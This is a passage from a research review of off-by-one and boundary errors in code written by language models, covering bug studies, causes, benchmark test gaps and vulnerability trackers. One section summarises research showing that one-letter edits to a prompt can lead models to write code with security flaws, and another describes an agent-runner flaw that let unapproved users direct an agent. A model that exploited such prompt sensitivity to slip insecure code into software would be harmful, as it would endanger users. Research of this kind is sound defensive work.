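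An out-of-bounds access isn't necessarily an off-by-one error. The index may be wrong by a thousand, or the program may have reserved far too little memory.

The sorting also has a known bias. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the errors and checked its labels against 300 runtime errors that two people had labelled by hand. The labels matched in 81 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the programming language. When a program stopped with a segmentation fault, a crash caused by an invalid memory access that gives few details, GPT-4.1-mini tended to choose "out of bounds". In the C++ sample, 22 percent of the errors with that label had another cause, and the model missed 3 percent of the real out-of-bounds errors. Correcting for both would lower the out-of-bounds share in C++ from 60 to about 48 percent. Out-of-bounds errors would still be the largest category, and the researchers report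 that a similar correction didn't change their overall trends.

The models were small or, by August 2026, outdated, and they worked without a compiler or other tools. A coding agent that can compile and run its own programs would probably catch many of these crashes before a user saw them, but it would have more trouble noticing a wrong answer.

### Memory errors and severity grades

*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compares model-written programs with human ones, which *Unreliable in Practice?* does not. It uses sanitizers, checks built into a program that report memory and arithmetic errors as it runs. In C++ code from three open-weight models, reads or writes beyond a block of heap memory (memory a program requests while running) were about ten times as frequent as in human code, and signed integer overflows were about eight times as frequent. However, the category of out-of-bounds reads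 was more common in the human code. These categories don't separate off-by-one errors from larger ones, and the paper makes no claim about the leading commercial models.

Overflow can also corrupt memory. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that seven models repeatedly wrote lines such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which requests memory for `n` integers, without checking for overflow. Suppose an integer takes four bytes and the computer stores sizes as 32-bit numbers. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, the product is 4 more than the number of values that 32 bits can represent, so it wraps around to 4. The program receives space for one integer and may then try to write more than a billion.

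The study found vulnerabilities in 67 percent of the code for memory-allocation prompts and 87 percent of the code for integer-arithmetic prompts. Overflow is a particular risk in these tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary code. The danger also depends on who controls `n` and on the computer. With 64-bit sizes, `n` would have to be vastly larger for this multiplication to overflow.

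Studies that grade severity use broader categories. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found 77 types of weakness in 861 vulnerable AI-written files from GitHub. It gave each type the average score of published vulnerabilities of that type on the standard ten-point severity scale. The five highest averages, from 8.57 to 8.76, were for code that lets an attacker inject commands and for passwords or other credentials written into the program. These averages include vulnerabilities in code written by anyone, so they don't measure how dangerous the AI-written files are.

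*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined bug fixes that AI agents had proposed. New bugs in those fixes were less common than untidy or repetitive code, but they often received the most severe grade, "blocker". This finding covers bugs in general, not boundary errors in particular.

Security databases grade the severity of individual off-by-one errors, regardless of whether AI wrote the code. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists one from March 2026, graded "moderate", in yauzl, a JavaScript library for opening zip files. The error was in a loop condition in the code that reads a file's timestamp. GCVE also lists one in the file-copying program rsync that could write outside an array on the stack, the area of memory involved in the `strncat` attack.

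### Documented incidents

No public case clearly links serious harm to an off-by-one error written by an AI. In the nearest cases, the bug was a different kind of boundary error, it is unclear whether an AI wrote the code, or the consequences were mild.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities in AI-written code, listed 78 between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical. The tracker starts with a published fix, finds the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines, and looks for the marks that AI coding tools leave in a project's history. A language model then judges whether that change caused the vulnerability. *Vibe Security Radar* acknowledges that this method misses code from tools that leave no mark and vulnerabilities without a public fix.

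One of the tracker's cases is a boundary error in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. An administrator could restrict access through a chat service to a list of approved users. When the list was empty, the program should have let nobody in, but two versions let in unapproved users. Someone with access to the chat service could then make the agent take actions without permission. Georgia Tech SSLab links the error to the coding tool Claude Code and rates its severity as high. Like the list-rotation code that crashes on an empty list, this is a boundary error but not an off-by-one error. Boundary errors can therefore be serious even when they don't crash the program or corrupt its memory.

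Vibe Security Radar's *OSV-2026-371* (2026) describes a memory error in tinyobjloader, a C++ library for loading 3D models. The library's function for reading decimal numbers could read past the end of the text if a number was malformed. OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service, found the error in March 2026. OSV (2026), a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates its severity as medium, while Vibe Security Radar rates it as high. The label "READ 1" in OSV's crash record means that the program read one byte, not that its index was off by one.

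The evidence that AI introduced this error is weak. GitHub Copilot and Claude Code had helped rewrite the library's parser a few days earlier, partly to add bounds checks. The tracker used three models to check whether the rewrite caused the error. GPT-5.4 returned a yes, and the other two ran out of turns before returning an answer. The old parser also called the faulty function, so the rewrite may only have added another way to reach an existing error.

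*Off-By-One*, a page in a personal catalogue of bugs in AI-written code, has clearer examples of the error. In one project, an indexing mistake gave each team's tasks the files meant for the previous team, causing 903 wrong assignments. Another program calculated a video's frame rate by dividing the number of frames by the time between the first and last. For 60 frames spanning one second, it reported 60 frames per second instead of 59, because 60 frames have only 59 intervals between them. With two frames, it would have reported double the true rate. The catalogue reports no serious harm from either mistake, and its evidence that AI wrote the code in these two projects is indirect.

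Reports of larger failures often don't identify the fault. The summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026) attributes a major outage to AI-generated code and insufficient oversight, without describing what was wrong with the code. Silent boundary errors are even less likely to appear in such records. If a shop wrongly charges for shipping on orders of exactly 50, a customer may complain and a developer may change one character, but probably nobody will file a public report.

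## Why a model writes the wrong boundary

A language model writes a program one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or an operator. The operators `>` and `>=` are usually one token each. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability based on the request and the code so far, and the software that runs the model picks one. The faulty `ships_free` was correct until the token after `total`, where the software picked `>` instead of `>=`.

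There are four main explanations for a wrong pick like this:

- Both operators are common in such a place, and the surrounding text may not favour the right one strongly enough.
- The code that models learn from contains the same mistakes.
- Models make errors in working out what a program will do when it runs.
- The request doesn't make clear what should happen at the limit.

More than one of these causes may contribute to the same error. They are narrower than the six that Chen and colleagues proposed, which cover coding mistakes of all kinds.

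### Both versions look normal

Programmers often write both `total > 50` and `total >= 50`, and either would look normal in a function about shipping. This explanation assumes that a model's choice depends heavily on what code usually looks like, and that there is often little evidence for which operator is right. For `ships_free`, the evidence is the words "or more" in the request.

If this is right, boundary errors should often be small slips in otherwise sound code and should vary between attempts. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so if `>=` has a probability of 98 percent and `>` has 2 percent, about one attempt in 50 goes wrong. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the error appears only where the wrong operator is the most probable, and in those cases it appears in nearly every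 attempt.

Errors should also become more common as programs get longer. Suppose a program contains *n* boundary choices and each one goes wrong independently with probability *p*. Then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model makes 30 independent choices with a 2 percent chance of error at each, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 percent. Cutting the chance of error at each choice to 0.2 percent lowers the total to about 6 percent.

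The same formula shows why good results on short exercises can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 13 of 542 short Python exercises (2.4 percent) in the 2025 comparison described earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that each exercise had three boundary choices and that every failure was a boundary error. The error rate per choice would then be about 0.8 percent, and a program with 30 such choices would have a 22 percent chance of containing at least one boundary error.

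The boundary choices in a real program aren't fully independent. If a model treats every range in a program as excluding its end, one misunderstanding can produce many errors. In the extreme case, 2 percent of programs would have all 30 choices wrong and the rest would have none. The average would still be 0.6 errors per program, but far fewer programs would contain an error than if the choices were independent.

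Some evidence for this explanation comes from a study of Codex. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, used an existing collection of single-statement bugs and their fixes from Java projects. They gave Codex the code before each bug and let it continue. Codex sometimes wrote the original bug and sometimes the fix, and it gave about the same probability to its text in both cases. It gave a lower probability when it wrote something else. Its probabilities were therefore little help in telling a known bug from a known fix.

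This comparison is indirect, though, because it sets bugs in some places against fixes in others, and all of them are completions that Codex produced. A more direct test would compare the probabilities of the buggy and fixed versions at the same place.

The main objection to this explanation is that the surrounding text often determines the correct operator. "Orders of 50 or more" means `>=`, and a model that handles English well should give that operator nearly all the probability. Both versions look normal, which explains why the wrong one doesn't stand out but not why a model would write it. The explanation is also hard to refute, since almost any one-token mistake fits it.

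### Bugs in the training code

The public code used to train models contains mistakes that nobody had found at the time. Training makes a model better at predicting that code, including its bugs. If this is an important source of boundary errors, models should reproduce particular known bugs, sometimes exactly, and do so less often for bugs that appeared after their training data was collected.

Jesse and colleagues tested the prediction about known bugs. They started with 63,923 fixes from 1,000 popular Java projects. After they removed duplicates and fixes that came with other changes, 16,899 remained. The table shows how often three models wrote the old bug or the fix.

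| Model | Old bug | Fix | Neither | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (Davinci, the larger version) | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion parameters | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |

Codex was about twice as likely to write the known bug as the known fix. The researchers tested only places where a person had already made a mistake, so the ratio doesn't measure how often Codex writes bugs in ordinary code. Most completions matched neither version, and the researchers judged about 90 percent of a sample of 401 of these to be wrong in some other way. The known bugs include wrong variable names, calls to the wrong function and conditions with a part missing. They are about as small as boundary errors, but the study doesn't count boundary errors separately.

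It is also unclear whether Codex had memorized these bugs. Programmers had fixed all of them by February 2019, and the researchers date the training data for the two Codex models to 2020 and 2021. Up-to-date copies of the projects would have contained the fixes, but older copies could still have contained the bugs. The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted a median of 265 commits before they were fixed, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the correct version. A long-lived bug has more time to spread into other copies, but it may also last longer because it looks right, in which case a model could write it without having seen it.

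In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on seven models, including GPT-4o. They used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. The researchers gave each model the code before a faulty line, had it write the next line, and measured how similar the text was to the original bug and to the fix. On average, a model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the fix and 149 that matched or resembled the bug.

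Models did worse on bug-prone lines than on ordinary lines from the same files. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line exactly for 12.27 percent of the bug-prone lines and 29.85 percent of the ordinary ones. On `if` statements, where many boundary comparisons occur, GPT-3.5 wrote 33 lines closer to the fix, 23 closer to the bug and 95 that resembled neither.

GPT-4o's results look like memorization, because 82.61 percent of its buggy lines were exact copies of the old bug. Across all seven models, the share was about 40 percent by the paper's counts, slightly below the 44 percent in its abstract. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in its training data.

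| GPT-4o's line | Defects4J | ConDefects |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the fix | 151 | 212 |
| Identical to the bug | 152 | 117 |
| Closer to the fix | 26 | 330 |
| Closer to the bug | 32 | 450 |
| Like neither | 185 | 790 |

On the newer faults, exact copies fell from 83 to 21 percent of the buggy lines. Part of the drop is probably because the newer code was less predictable, since exact matches also fell among the correct lines, from 85 to 39 percent. But exact matches fell more among the buggy lines, and exact fixes now outnumbered exact bugs by almost two to one. This suggests that GPT-4o had memorized some of the older bugs.

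Guo and colleagues emphasize that the overall ratio of correct to buggy lines stayed close to one to one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bug and its fix often differ by only a few characters. A line that resembles both may be classified as closer to either one almost by chance.

The best objection to the training-data explanation is that some places in code are easy to get wrong, even for a person or model that has never seen the bug before. In one of the study's examples, a program compares two shapes, `p1` and `p2`. The original programmer set `iterator2` from `p1` instead of `p2`, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. A person could do this by copying the line above and forgetting to change the number, and a model could do it by relying heavily on the line above to predict the next one.

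### Bugs in the code being continued

A model can pick up mistakes from the unfinished program it is asked to complete, as well as from bugs in its training data. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took correct solutions to HumanEval tasks, cut them off partway and replaced one operator in the part they kept with its opposite, such as `+=` with `-=`. The 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model correctly completed 54.9 percent of the unaltered beginnings but only 3.1 percent of the altered ones. It solved 9.3 percent of the tasks when given no partial code.

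On real mistakes from programming contests, the same model's success rate fell from 37.8 to 4.3 percent. In the HumanEval tests, the model most often failed because it wrote much the same continuation as it had before the change. This happened in about 90 percent of the tasks with a failure.

The study's design partly explains the size of the drop. Dinh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original program fail, so a model that carried on as if nothing had changed would almost always fail too. The models were also small and old, and they could only add code, whereas a current coding agent can correct earlier lines. Still, the study shows how one wrong limit in a project could lead to more. If existing code treats an end position as included when the rest of the project excludes it, a model that adds a loop may get the limit wrong even though the same loop would be correct elsewhere.

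### Mistakes about what the code does

To write `windows` correctly, a model has to work out where the last run starts and then allow for `range` leaving out its end. A programmer who is unsure can work through a short list by hand. This explanation assumes that models do something similar when they write code, and make mistakes doing it.

This explanation predicts that models should also make errors when they predict what code will output, particularly about whether a loop runs one more time. They should make more errors on complicated programs and far fewer if they can run the code. The earlier finding that out-of-bounds errors are more common on harder problems fits this explanation, although harder programs also contain more boundary choices. The finding that step-by-step prompts barely reduced those errors fits less well.

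Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked nine models to predict the output of Python programs. In their opening example, a model misreads a loop by one iteration. The program has a set called `arr` that starts with one item, and a loop that continues while `len(arr) < n`. When `n` is 1, the condition `1 < 1` is false, so the loop never runs and the program returns 1. Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered that the loop would run once and the program would return 3. It gave the right answer after being told that this was wrong. But when the researchers renamed `arr` to the meaningless `eAJMfVcq`, it still failed after five rounds of feedback.

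They then tested this sensitivity systematically, with five changes that don't affect a program's behaviour. The most relevant here is loop unrolling, which takes the last one or two passes out of a loop and writes them separately after it. The loop's limit drops, for example from `n` to `n - 1`, and the reader has to notice that the extra code makes up for it. The table shows, for three of the models, the percentage of LiveCodeBench's 479 contest programs whose output the model predicted correctly.

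| Change | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 100.0 | 62.6 |
| Rename a variable | 98.5 | 68.1 | 76.6 |
| Mirror a comparison | 81.0 | 76.0 | 58.5 |
| Swap `if` and `else` | 78.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.1 |
| Unroll a loop | 29.0 | 29.6 | 18.4 |

GPT-5.2 dropped 68 points on loop unrolling, and Gemini 3 dropped 70. The researchers conclude that even the best models lack a stable understanding of what code means.

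The drop after unrolling may mostly reflect how many programs had a loop that could be unrolled. The percentages appear to be shares of all the programs, including those without a suitable loop. If only about 30 percent of the programs had one, a model that made no mistakes would score about 30 percent. This could explain why all nine models kept between 24 and 33 percent of their original scores, both on this benchmark and on a second one of 800 functions. It would be surprising if a 3-billion-parameter model and Gemini 3 were almost equally sensitive to the change.

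The same problem affects the other changes, but some of the differences between models must be real. GPT-5.2 got 98.5 percent right after renaming, so at least that share of the programs had a renamed version. Gemini 3 got only 68.1 percent, so it failed on at least 30 percent of the programs after a change that shouldn't matter. Those failures might be timeouts rather than mistakes in following the code, because the tests had a five-minute limit.

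Experts also checked the models' explanations of their correct answers on the unaltered programs. They found flawed reasoning behind 55.1 percent of the correct answers from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), 10.3 percent from Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.2 percent from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. These figures are less certain because, as the researchers acknowledge, the two newest models may have seen the LiveCodeBench programs in training.

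The labels also aren't always right. In one example, a program counts the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, and the correct count is 7. Llama 3.2 first answered 8 and then, after feedback, 7. The paper presents the second answer as soundly reasoned, but the model's explanation makes a fencepost error by including only 1 and 2 from the first range, which would give 6.

The main objection to this explanation is that it covers only some boundary errors. It works well for `windows`, where the limit depends on how the loop behaves. But `ships_free` has almost no execution to trace, and anyone who knows what `>` means can see what happens at 50. Predicting an output is also a different task from writing a program, so a model could do one well and the other badly.

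### Requests that leave the limit open

A request for "the numbers between 1 and 10" has several reasonable readings. If unclear requests cause many boundary errors, removing information about a limit from a request should produce more of them, and adding it should prevent them. Different models might also make the same apparent mistake because they share the most natural reading.

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on altered versions of the short HumanEval tasks and 1,055 longer tasks from LiveCodeBench. They removed one requirement, replaced precise words with vaguer ones, or added typing and formatting errors. The requirements they removed included limits, ordering rules and instructions for unusual cases.

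| Change to the request | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one requirement | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Use vaguer words | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Add typing and formatting errors | −1.5 points | −0.4 points |

Better models weren't much less affected on the short tasks. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points when a requirement was missing.

LiveCodeBench tasks give much of their information more than once, in the description, the list of limits, the input format and the worked examples, so if one of these is missing, the others often make up for it. Examples can do the same for a boundary. One HumanEval task in the study asks for a function that inserts a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. The altered version asks only for the number to be inserted "into the input list", which doesn't rule out adding one at the end. But both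 versions include an example in which inserting 4 into [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], which is enough to show that nothing goes at the end.

The small average change on LiveCodeBench also reflects losses and gains that partly offset each other. With one requirement removed, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 69 tasks that it had solved and solved 54 that it had failed. Akli and colleagues examined those 54 successes and attributed 19 to removing a limit or other condition that had led the model to the wrong algorithm. They suggest that in one task, a note that road lengths could reach 10^9 had prompted the model to use a shortcut that works only for some road networks. These explanations are interpretations of individual cases, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the changes may be due to chance.

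Rewording the problem description fixed Qwen2.5-Coder's program in 52 LiveCodeBench tasks. In four of these, the researchers concluded that a clearer description of a limit, such as "divisors smaller than *x*", had prevented an off-by-one error. In other cases, the rewording led the model to rewrite the program, which happened to remove a boundary or indexing bug.

The experiments show that missing information can cause errors, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The 11.8-point drop covers every kind of requirement, not just boundaries, and the tests still checked for details missing from the altered requests, so some of the failures were reasonable readings of a poor request. Akli and colleagues cite earlier work that found ambiguities worth repairing in about 44 percent of benchmark descriptions, but that figure isn't limited to boundaries either. Missing information also can't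 explain the error in `ships_free`, since the request included the words "50 or more".

### Small edits and signals inside the model

Changing a request without changing its meaning can show whether a model wrote the wrong boundary because the request was unclear or because two versions of the code were almost equally likely. If one mistyped letter turns a correct program into a faulty one, missing information can't be the reason.

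Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, tested whether small changes to a request lead models to write code with security flaws. They used three open-weight models with 30 to 70 billion parameters and tasks in five programming languages. For each token in a request, they made 18 altered versions, most with one or three letters changed. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" kept the request understandable but made DeepSeek-Coder leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside the chosen folder.

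These changes weren't just random variation between attempts. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, and when they repeated the original requests three times, the results differed in only 2 of 324 cases. They found similar effects at temperature 0.8, where they compared ten programs for each version of a request. At most positions, only a few of the 18 edits made a difference. We would expect this if the secure and insecure versions had similar probabilities, so that a small edit in the right place could change which one the model wrote.

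Sternfeld and colleagues also examined the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They recorded these at the end of the request, before the model wrote any code. For each type of flaw, they trained a simple classifier to predict which versions of the request would produce a working, secure program. They measured each classifier's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

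The average was 0.753 for flaws that a programmer would fix by adding a check or another step, such as making sure a file path stays inside a folder, and 0.674 for flaws that usually depend on a single choice, such as a weak algorithm or an unsafe setting. The researchers suggest that a model settles a program's overall structure early but leaves some individual choices until it reaches them.

If boundary errors work the same way, they may arise through two different processes. Forgetting to handle an empty list would be like the missing check, and its cause might already be present when the model starts to write. Picking `>` instead of `>=` would be like the unsafe setting, and the choice might not be settled until the model writes that token. But the study didn't test boundary errors, and the difference between its two groups was modest. The researchers also sorted the flaws by hand, apparently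 after seeing the scores, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

Dinh and colleagues tried to locate the mistake by looking for lines containing a token much less probable than the model's preferred one. They had another model rewrite the most suspicious line and then completed the program. In the tests with reversed operators, this raised CodeGen's success rate from 3.1 to 24.9 percent. For real mistakes from contests, the rate rose only from 4.3 to 7.2 percent, which was worse than discarding the partial code. Models often assign a low probability to a deliberately reversed operator, but they seem to assign higher probabilities to mistakes that people actually make, which agrees with what Jesse and colleagues found for Codex.

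None of this fully separates a close choice between tokens from a mistake in following the program. If `>` and `>=` have nearly equal probabilities, the surrounding text hasn't led the model to favor either one. If the model gives the wrong operator a probability of 99 percent, it has probably made an earlier mistake, such as miscounting the passes of a loop, or has learned the wrong version. But a model that can't follow the loop may also give both operators nearly equal probabilities. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record the probabilities at each boundary error and then test whether giving the model the correct number of passes changes them.

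Guo and colleagues generated several lines for each bug-prone place and chose the one most similar to the rest, which should filter out most random slips. Among the chosen lines that resembled the bug or the fix, only about 51 percent were closer to the fix, roughly the same as without this selection. Models therefore seem to produce the wrong version repeatedly in places where people have already made a mistake, though random slips may still be more common elsewhere.

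### What longer reasoning and running code should change

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and coding agents can run and revise their programs. The expected effects of these practices differ across the four explanations.

Mistakes about what the code does should decline the most. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were already nearly perfect at predicting the output of unaltered programs, and an agent that can run the code doesn't need to predict its output. If it runs the faulty `windows` on five letters and compares the result with the four expected pairs, it can easily see that one is missing.

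Reasoning should also reduce slips between two normal-looking versions, because it gives a model a second chance to compare the code with the request. In the earlier example of 30 choices, a check that caught nine out of ten slips would reduce the chance of a faulty program from 45 percent to about 6 percent. But running the code helps only if the agent tries the right input, which for `ships_free` is an order of exactly 50.

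Reasoning's effect on learned bugs is less clear. When Guo and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it wrote 192 lines that matched or resembled the fix and 178 that matched or resembled the bug. About 37 percent of the buggy lines were exact copies, well below GPT-4o's 83 percent but similar to GPT-4's 38 percent. Reasoning did not remove the problem, but the test asked for a single line and didn't let the model run any code.

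Running code and reasoning for longer should help least with boundary errors caused by unclear requests. An agent can run a function and confirm that it returns the numbers 2 to 9, but the result won't show whether the user also wanted 1 and 10. Longer reasoning may help a model notice the ambiguity, and it can then look for an answer elsewhere in the project or ask the user. If models get better at everything else, unclear requests will probably account for a growing share of the remaining boundary errors.

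## Why tests often miss the input that shows the error

Tests with orders of 20 and 80 give full branch coverage of `ships_free`, but both the correct and the faulty versions pass them. Branch coverage requires an input on each side of the limit, but any input on that side will do. Branch coverage works better for `windows`, because covering the loop fully requires at least one test that runs its body, and any such test with a `k` of 1 or more triggers the fault.

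### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Adding random tests helps less than one might expect. If a fault has difficulty *d* for inputs drawn at random from some range, and each test draws its input independently, then:

chance that at least one of *n* tests triggers the fault = 1 − *d*^*n*

For whole-number orders from 0 to 999, one value in a thousand triggers the fault in `ships_free`, so *d* is 0.999. The probability that a hundred random tests include an order of 50 is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. It takes 693 tests to raise the chance above 50 percent and about 3,000 to raise it to 95 percent. If the shop records orders in cents, the range from 0.00 to 999.99 has 100,000 amounts, and a hundred random tests have a 0.1 percent chance of including 50.00.

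A tester who knows the shop's rule can try an order of 50. The usual advice is to test each limit and the nearest value on either side, in this case 49, 50 and 51. Testers call this boundary value analysis. The table shows which of these orders would expose some possible mistakes in the condition.

| Condition in the program | 49 | 50 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total > 50` | | wrong | |
| `total >= 51` | | wrong | |
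| `total >= 49` | wrong | | |
| `total == 50` | | | wrong |
| `total <= 50` | wrong | | wrong |

Orders of 20 and 80 would expose only the mistakes in the last two rows. Testers who check values next to the limit still have to choose the right ones. If orders can include cents, the nearest value below the limit of 50 is 49.99. Tests at 49, 50 and 51 would all pass with the condition `total > 49`, even though it wrongly gives free shipping to an order of 49.50.

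### How a benchmark's tests missed faulty programs

HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python tasks mentioned earlier, averages 9.6 tests per task. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined how many faulty programs pass those tests. They used their system, EvalPlus, to expand the benchmark into HumanEval+, which averages 764.1 tests per task, about 80 times as many.

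EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT a task's reference solution and asks for difficult inputs, about 30 per task. A program then alters these inputs repeatedly for up to an hour, for example by changing a whole number by one, or by removing or repeating an item in a list. Changes of one are well suited to finding off-by-one errors. If an error appears only when the input is 50, they can turn 49 or 51 into 50. For 83 of the tasks, the researchers wrote conditions that reject invalid inputs. The expected results come from reference solutions, which they rewrote and retested.

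The larger test sets lowered the scores of almost all 26 models in the study. GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent and ChatGPT's from 73.2 to 63.4 percent. For GPT-4, this is a drop from 145 tasks passed to 125, so 20 of its programs, about one in seven of those that had passed, failed on inputs that the original tests lacked. The study doesn't count how many of these had boundary errors. Its main example is a different kind of error, in which a ChatGPT program sorts a list and then loses the order by converting it to a set.

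Most of the extra tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also made smaller collections, each with the original tests and only enough new ones to meet a particular goal. The table shows how many of GPT-4's 20 faulty programs each collection exposed, calculated from the model's scores.

| Goal for the added tests | Tests per task | Faulty programs exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No tests added | 9.6 | 0 |
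| Same branch coverage as HumanEval+ | 11.3 | 4 |
| Same mutants detected | 11.4 | 9 |
| Same faulty programs from other models detected | 13.8 | 16 |
| All three goals | 16.1 | 17 |
| All of HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 20 |

Sixteen well-chosen tests per task did nearly as well as 764. The test sets chosen for coverage and those chosen to catch mutants were almost the same size, but the latter exposed more than twice as many of the faulty programs. This is consistent with the `ships_free` example, where orders of 20 and 80 satisfy branch coverage, but catching a mutant with `>` in place of `>=` requires an order of 50.

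Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. Five failed on corner cases such as an empty list, ten had faulty logic and three were too slow. One of those ten checks whether a date is valid. Its condition for rejecting the 31st in 30-day months rejects it in every month, because `and` takes precedence over `or` in Python. None of the original tests exposed this, although 31 is the largest valid day number. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) later found that 21 of the 164 original solutions fail the HumanEval+ tests.

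The strongest models now solve nearly all of these tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a score of 95.24 percent on HumanEval+ for Claude Opus 5, higher than GPT-4's score on the original, easier tests. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, attributes most of the remaining errors on HumanEval and MBPP to problems in the benchmarks. The expanded versions can still show differences between small models. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 34.1 and 78.0 percent on HumanEval+ and between 46.0 and 71.2 percent on MBPP+. Some high scores may partly reflect training on similar tasks, a risk that EvalPlus mentions on its leaderboard.

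Even the expanded tests do not guarantee that a program is correct. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses 540 of the 542 tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, leaving out two because their reference solutions fail their own tests. In that study, about 10 percent of the generated programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

### Faulty programs that experts' tests accept

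Programming contest organizers have a stronger reason to test carefully, because a faulty program that passes can change who wins. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, checked the official tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a competitive programming site. They had coding agents write new tests from each problem's description and one human solution, without access to the official tests. They then ran the new tests on 20,375 human-written programs that AtCoder had accepted.

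Tests written by an agent using GPT-5.4 exposed 589 faulty programs, or 2.9 percent. Each failed on an input that the problem allowed. Tests from five agents together exposed at least 906. A language model labelled 64 of the 589 as off-by-one errors, 55 as boundary errors and 55 as out-of-bounds errors, about 30 percent in total. The researchers treat these labels as indicative only, because a second, independent labelling agreed with 43 percent of a sample. The 589 are also weak evidence about the mix of faults in contest programs in general, because they include only faults that the official tests missed and the agent's tests caught.

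One of the accepted programs creates a table with `n` entries, numbered from 0, and writes to entry `i + 1` for each `i` up to `k`. If `k` is `n - 1`, it writes to entry `n`, one past the end, and crashes, but for smaller `k` it stays within the table. Another program looks for the longest piece of text that occurs twice without overlapping. It handles the first row of its table separately and does not update the result there, so it returns 0 instead of 1 for the text "aa".

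The study also supports the earlier calculation about random inputs. On programs that AtCoder had rejected for wrong answers or crashes, each agent's tests came within 1.7 percentage points of the official tests' detection rate, while 50 random inputs per problem caught 10.9 points fewer. On a separate set of 24 problems, the first random input exposed 65 percent as many faulty programs as 20 random inputs did. From the sixth input on, each additional random input exposed only another 0.4 percent of the faulty programs, compared with 2.6 percent for each additional input from an agent. The formula above predicts this levelling off, because a few random inputs are enough to expose faults with a low difficulty, and hardly any random input triggers the rest.

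### Patches that pass a project's tests

A project's existing tests may not check what a new change is supposed to fix. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied 212 past changes (187 bug fixes and 25 small new features) to eight open-source C projects, including the video library FFmpeg. They gave GPT-4o, Ministral3 (14 billion parameters) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion) the relevant file and a description of the change, and let each model try once. They ran the project's tests on the results where they could, and two people independently judged each patch by hand.

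The table covers the seven projects that have tests. The last column is the number of passing patches minus the number of correct ones. This is the minimum number of incorrect patches that passed, because some correct patches may have failed.

| Model | Passed the tests | Judged correct | Passed but wrong (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 | 60 | 64 |
| Ministral3 | 84 | 30 | 54 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 77 | 43 | 34 |

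More than half of the GPT-4o patches that passed the tests were wrong, and most of those were for FFmpeg. The researchers tested 56 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches, and all 56 passed. But they judged only 10 of the 75 correct, so at least 46 of the 56 were wrong.

The main reason is that many of the original changes came without a test for the bug or feature. The old tests could check only whether a patch had broken something else. In 13 cases in these seven projects, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, and unchanged code will normally pass any test it passed before. Similarly, if a project tests `ships_free` only with 20 and 80, a patch meant to correct the result for 50 will pass even if it does nothing.

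The study doesn't separate boundary errors from other mistakes, and all three models are small or old by late 2026. But gaps in the tests don't depend on the model, and newer benchmarks built from real projects have them too. The audit behind *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 200 tasks for various problems, including tests that miss part of the required change.

### Which inputs models choose for tests

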